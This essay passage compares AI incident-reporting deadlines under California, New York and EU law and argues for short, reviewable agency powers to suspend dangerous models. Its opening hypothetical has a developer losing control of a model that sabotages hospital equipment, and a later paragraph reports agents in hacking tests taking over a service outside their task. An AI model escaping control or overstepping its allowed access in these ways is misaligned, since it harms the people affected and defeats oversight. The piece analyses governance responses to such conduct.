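Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday in early 2027, a large developer learns that it has lost control of its model and that the model has injured patients by interfering with a hospital's equipment. More patients are in danger. The developer sells the model in California, New York and the EU. It has also signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for the incident reports that the AI Act requires "without undue delay".

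| Latest time for a report | Who must hear | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | The police or another suitable authority (SB 53) | Use their ordinary powers |
| Wednesday | The EU's AI Office, if the attack has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure | Demand information, evaluate the model, ask for a recall |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | New York's office (RAISE Act) | Record the incident, but not withdraw the model |
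| Thursday of the following week | The EU's AI Office, if a patient has died but the disruption is less severe | The same as on Wednesday |
| Tuesday, 15 days after the discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services (SB 53) | Pass the report to other officials |
| No deadline | The federal government | Restrict foreigners' access through export controls |

The developer has to call someone within a day, but a local police force knows little about how to stop an AI model. The Commission can ask for a recall but may not learn of the problem for more than a week. The federal government could act within hours, as it did in June, but no general federal law requires the developer to tell it anything. In practice, the patients depend on the developer to shut the model down on Monday morning and warn the hospital without waiting for these deadlines.

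If a developer's testers found that an unreleased model could design a lethal toxin, but nobody had been hurt, none of the deadlines in the table would start, because they all depend on an incident. The EU comes closest to requiring a warning, since the developer must assess the risk and, under the code, send the AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on sale. The IAPS proposal mainly addressed discoveries like this one, made while defenders still have time to prepare. Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring developers to report, within a few days, any test result that crosses one of their own danger thresholds.

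### Do agencies know enough to use these powers?

The best argument for compulsion is that a company may move too slowly when stopping would cost it money. Lutnick's order took effect within hours, whereas OpenAI let its hacking tests resume in July after agents had taken over a service outside their task. A public body can also apply the same rule to every developer and answer to elected politicians for its decisions, but there was little of that accountability in the Fable 5 order. At Kessler's hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that officials were making policy through private letters to individual companies.

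The usual objection to these powers is that agencies don't understand the models well enough. The Fable 5 case provides some evidence for this. Anthropic says the US government helped test the model's safeguards before release, yet three days after release the Commerce Department ordered the restriction over something that older models could apparently do too. The department may have known more than it disclosed, but it gave no technical reasons in its letter, so outsiders can't judge any it had.

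The EU has more formal safeguards against a hasty decision but is short of specialists. The European Commission's AI Office has 40 staff working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A scientific panel that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio advises them, and they can hire outside experts. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure facilities for testing models. These resources should help, but the AI Office will still depend on developers for much of its information about their unreleased models.

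Officials' lack of expertise is a stronger objection to a long ban than to a short pause. An official doesn't need to know how a model works to see that it is attacking a hospital, and a mistaken pause of a few days does limited harm. Deciding which safeguards would make the model safe again takes far more knowledge, and a mistake can deprive millions of people of a useful product for months.

A good law could let an agency suspend a model immediately, but only for a week unless the agency publishes its reasons and independent experts check them. The agency could keep the details of an attack secret, as software researchers do. Developers might accept such a law, since Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supports a power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. Under a one-week limit, the Commerce Department would have had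 to justify the Fable 5 order by 19 June, which would have been difficult on the evidence Anthropic has described.
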